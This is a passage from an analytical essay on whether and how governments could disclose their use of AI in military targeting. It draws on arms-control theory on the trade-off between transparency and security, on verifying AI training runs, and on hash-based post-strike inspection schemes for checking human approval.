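A disclosure can also make things worse even if a rival believes it. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved changes to its targeting doctrine but did not release them, and Bloomberg reported on the text in June. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026) quotes the doctrine as anticipating "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The day after Bloomberg's report, Life.ru, a Russian outlet that receives funding from a Russian ministry, covered it in *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026) ("The Pentagon will entrust AI with choosing targets for strikes in future wars"). The headline omits the human monitors.

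A defender of disclosure could reply that secrecy did not prevent the alarm. If the Pentagon had released the doctrine itself, it could have explained what the monitors do and when they can stop an attack. But Life.ru could have chosen the same headline, and a Russian officer who read the full explanation might still have been alarmed, because software that starts an attack while a person watches is a bigger change than software that waits for an order.

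The effect of a true disclosure depends on what the rival believed before. A government that thought American software fired without permission would be relieved to learn that officers approve each strike, but one that thought the software was still experimental would be alarmed to learn that it had helped to hit 2,000 targets in four days. Both reactions would be reasonable, and a state whose programmes really are threatening should not expect disclosure to reassure its rivals.

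### The trade-off between transparency and security

The objection that disclosure exposes weaknesses has the most developed theory behind it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom agree not to arm because inspectors may also learn things that would help their own side in a war. Two states that made such an agreement could keep the same balance of power and save money. Fear of cheating cannot fully explain why they seldom do, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors in.

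Their model has two states, one that may build new arms and one that watches it. In each round the watcher either offers a settlement or acts against the builder, for example by attacking or building up its own forces. The builder decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it can still try to arm in secret. The watcher is more likely to catch this if the builder is open, but openness may also give the watcher an advantage in a war.

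Without an agreement, the builder stays closed and arms. An agreement saves both sides the costs of arming and conflict, and the watcher can use that saving to reward the builder for complying. Leaving out the discount for later rounds, the builder can be trusted not to arm in secret if

[p + d(1 − p)] × S ≥ pG − k

Here p is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given round, and d is the chance that the watcher detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the total saving from the agreement, G is what the builder would gain from the new arms, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, since the builder loses its reward either when it succeeds and reveals its new arms or when the watcher catches it first. The right side is the expected profit.

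In an invented example where p is 20%, S is 10, G is 30 and k is 1, the watcher needs at least a 37.5% chance of detecting an attempt. If the new arms are worth 45 instead of 30, it needs at least 75%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. When spies and satellites can meet it, the states can agree without inspections.

When they cannot, the builder has to open itself to monitoring, and a second limit applies. If the builder opens itself too much, the watcher learns enough that it would rather attack than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this limit the security requirement. If it capped detection at 60% in the example, the states could agree when the arms were worth 30 but not when they were worth 45. If monitoring revealed no other secrets, there would be no cap, and the states could agree however much the arms were worth.

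Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. Their most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. To convince the United States that the programmes had stopped, Iraq would have had to allow searches of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the Special Security Office, which protected Saddam as well as concealing weapons work. The CIA had already infiltrated inspection teams while trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him. On captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. American leaders took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

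Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies could see such large ships under construction. They failed to limit armies and air forces, whose civilian and military resources were hard to tell apart. Britain opposed inspections partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister for the navy, worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". Revealing this weakness might have calmed a rival, but it might also have frightened Britain's ally France, which might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

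Negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off, as they did during the Cold War. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept such inspections of their own factories either. The 1987 treaty instead allowed inspectors at a single missile factory, where a sensor identified banned missiles without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals objected more to hide incompetence than to protect military strength.

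This evidence supports the claim that the trade-off matters, but it does not show how often it is decisive. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their three periods account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of the arms races, not the number of agreements that fear of inspectors prevented. Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40% of arms-control agreements have no oversight, and called this a political choice. The finding is compatible with the theory, since governments may rely on their own spies and satellites where a treaty provides no inspectors.

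The model concerns agreements to limit arms, and a government that merely describes its military AI accepts no limit. It has no compliance to prove, so no minimum level of detection is required. But the danger of exposure remains, without the savings from an arms agreement to offset it. The theory thus gives governments a good reason to withhold facts that an enemy could use in a war, but no reason to withhold other facts.

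Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party, better sensors or a more open society could ease the trade-off. The trade-off also depends on what other secrets are kept in the same place, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites. Such separation would help less with targeting software, which has to use the secret intelligence an army wants to protect.

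### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that better sensors can make the problem worse. His example is an agreement under which China and the United States would declare every AI training run above a certain size. He draws three warnings from the history of arms control.

Evidence that a state is complying often comes from the same facilities and records as its secrets. A cluster of chips may serve commercial customers, scientists and intelligence agencies at once. Records showing the size of one training run could also reveal how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power.

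Better analysis helps spies as well as inspectors. AI could combine routine compliance records with satellite images, power consumption and job advertisements to work out a laboratory's schedule. A state that hands over records today also has to consider what an adversary might learn from them with future software.

Finally, politicians decide how much doubt they will accept. In 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Scientists had not calculated either number. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, for which inspections mattered most.

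Daley thinks these problems make one another worse. Fear of spying leads a state to restrict what it shows, which leaves doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis can speed up this cycle, because the inspected state has to assume its rival will learn more from every record.

This is a plausible account of how negotiations could fail, but Daley does not estimate how strong the effect is. The missile sensor of 1987 is a counterexample, since a better instrument made an agreement possible. It worked because inspectors could use it to answer one narrow question and learn little else. Daley proposes a similar remedy called "filterability", meaning that the inspected state should be able to check exactly what a monitoring system has collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have reduced leaks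 in six small verification tasks, but Daley calls it conjecture whether this would work for the largest computing clusters against a hostile state.

### Four ways to disclose who approves a target

Human approval of targets that software recommends is a narrow enough subject for comparing kinds of disclosure. A government could publish its rule on approval, publish total figures, tell a rival privately, or let inspectors examine some of its records.

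| Design | What the rival learns | What it could exploit | How it might be deceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the rule | Who must approve a strike, and by what standard | Very little, perhaps that cutting an officer's communications would delay strikes | A secret exception, or an approval that takes seconds |
| Publish aggregate figures | How many targets officers review, and for how long | The army's daily capacity, and how long a target has to move | One click that approves a hundred targets |
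| Tell the rival privately | Details too sensitive to publish, such as targets the software may not propose | The details, or the threat of leaking them | A false account that no journalist or legislator can contradict |
| Allow a limited inspection | Whether an officer approved a sample of strikes | Whatever the records reveal about sensors and tactics | Strikes missing from the records, or an officer who approves everything |

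Several governments have already published rules on human judgment, and The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists three different wordings among Australia's coalition partners. Readers sometimes misunderstand these rules. Horowitz (2025) writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Pentagon officials, think-tank experts and world leaders often cite an American requirement for a "human in the loop" that does not exist. A Chinese official who made the same mistake would be falsely reassured.

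Even a clear rule may achieve little. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that target-recommending software shapes a decision before a person is involved, and that officers under time pressure tend to trust it too much. An army could therefore obey a rule requiring an officer's approval while the software made most of the decisions in practice. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose making one named person accountable for each strike and having operators carefully review each recommended target at every stage. A rival would learn much more from a published rule in those terms than from a promise of "appropriate" judgment.

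Figures could show whether officers have time to follow the rule. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or one every 86 seconds. If a single officer had reviewed them all, approval would have meant very little, but 20 officers on duty around the clock would have had about 29 minutes for each target. The published figure does not show which case is closer to the truth, or how many of the targets came from software. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that critics at a September hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it.

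To be useful, the figures would have to include the number of reviewers, the usual review time and the share of recommendations that officers reject. Even then, a rejection rate of 1% could mean that the software was excellent or that nobody was checking its recommendations. The same figures would help an enemy. If reviews usually took 29 minutes, a missile crew would know to move more often than that, and an army that knew the maximum number of targets per day could build enough decoys to exceed it. According to ABC17 News, the former head of Central Command has already said publicly that its system could handle more than a thousand targets a day. This suggests that American commanders see some benefit in advertising the capacity, presumably to deter enemies rather than reassure them.

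Published totals also have a discouraging history. The League of Nations issued yearbooks of its members' armaments, and the last one appeared in the summer of 1940, while the German army was overrunning France (World Politics Review, *The Decline of Security Transparency Is Making the World Less Safe*).

In *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors*, Yarhi-Milo (2013) explains why an adversary might believe a secret assurance, even though giving one seems to carry little risk. A leader who faces strong opposition at home does take a risk, because the adversary could reveal the conversation and cause a scandal. Accepting that risk shows that the offer is serious. Yarhi-Milo's examples are Richard Nixon's secret assurances to Chinese leaders in 1972 and the talks between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization that led to the Oslo accord of 1993.

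This would work for some messages about AI but not others. If an American president privately told Beijing that officers approve every target, a leak would embarrass nobody, so the secrecy would add no credibility. A private promise that the software would never propose Chinese nuclear launchers as targets would be different, because members of Congress might call it a dangerous concession and Beijing would know that the president had taken a risk. The promise would also address a greater fear than an accidental strike. But Beijing would still have no way to check the software, and Washington would give up an option that its commanders might want in a war.

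**The limited inspection.** Because an army could change a weapon's settings after inspectors left, Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, proposes checking human control after an attack instead of before it. He developed the idea with the physicist Mark Gubrud, and Gubrud and Altmann (2013) set out an early version in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*. Altmann designed the scheme for remotely controlled weapons:

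1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls and the order to attack. The weapon separately records when it fired.
2. Software computes a hash from each record. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the original, and nobody can reconstruct the original from it.
3. An international organisation collects the hashes, while the army keeps the records.
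4. Months later, when the records no longer matter to the fighting, the organisation asks for some of them, either at random or because something looked suspicious. It computes the hashes again and checks that they match.

Governments could extend the scheme to recommended targets by also recording what the software proposed and when the officer opened and approved the proposal. Inspectors could then see whether approval had taken three seconds or ten minutes. They still could not tell whether the officer had thought about the decision or felt free to refuse.

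The records would reveal much about sensors and tactics, so Altmann would give them to an international organisation after a delay instead of to the rival. But a state may fear that its enemy has agents among the inspectors, as Coe and Vaynman's account of Iraq shows. A government could also cheat by keeping some strikes out of the system. Altmann suggests looking for attacks that reacted too quickly or involved too many drones for the available operators, which are among the clues Kallenborn describes. Technical checks on AI systems would also have to find hidden uses before a rival could fully trust the sample. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that testing a country's public AI products would not reveal its non-public ones.

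Altmann considers the cost negligible, because armies already record their remotely controlled attacks, and says the main obstacle is political will. He probably underestimates how reluctant an army would be to let outsiders judge its strikes, even a year later. But two governments could begin without a treaty by giving the hashes to an intermediary they both trusted and releasing the original records only after an incident that one of them wanted to explain.
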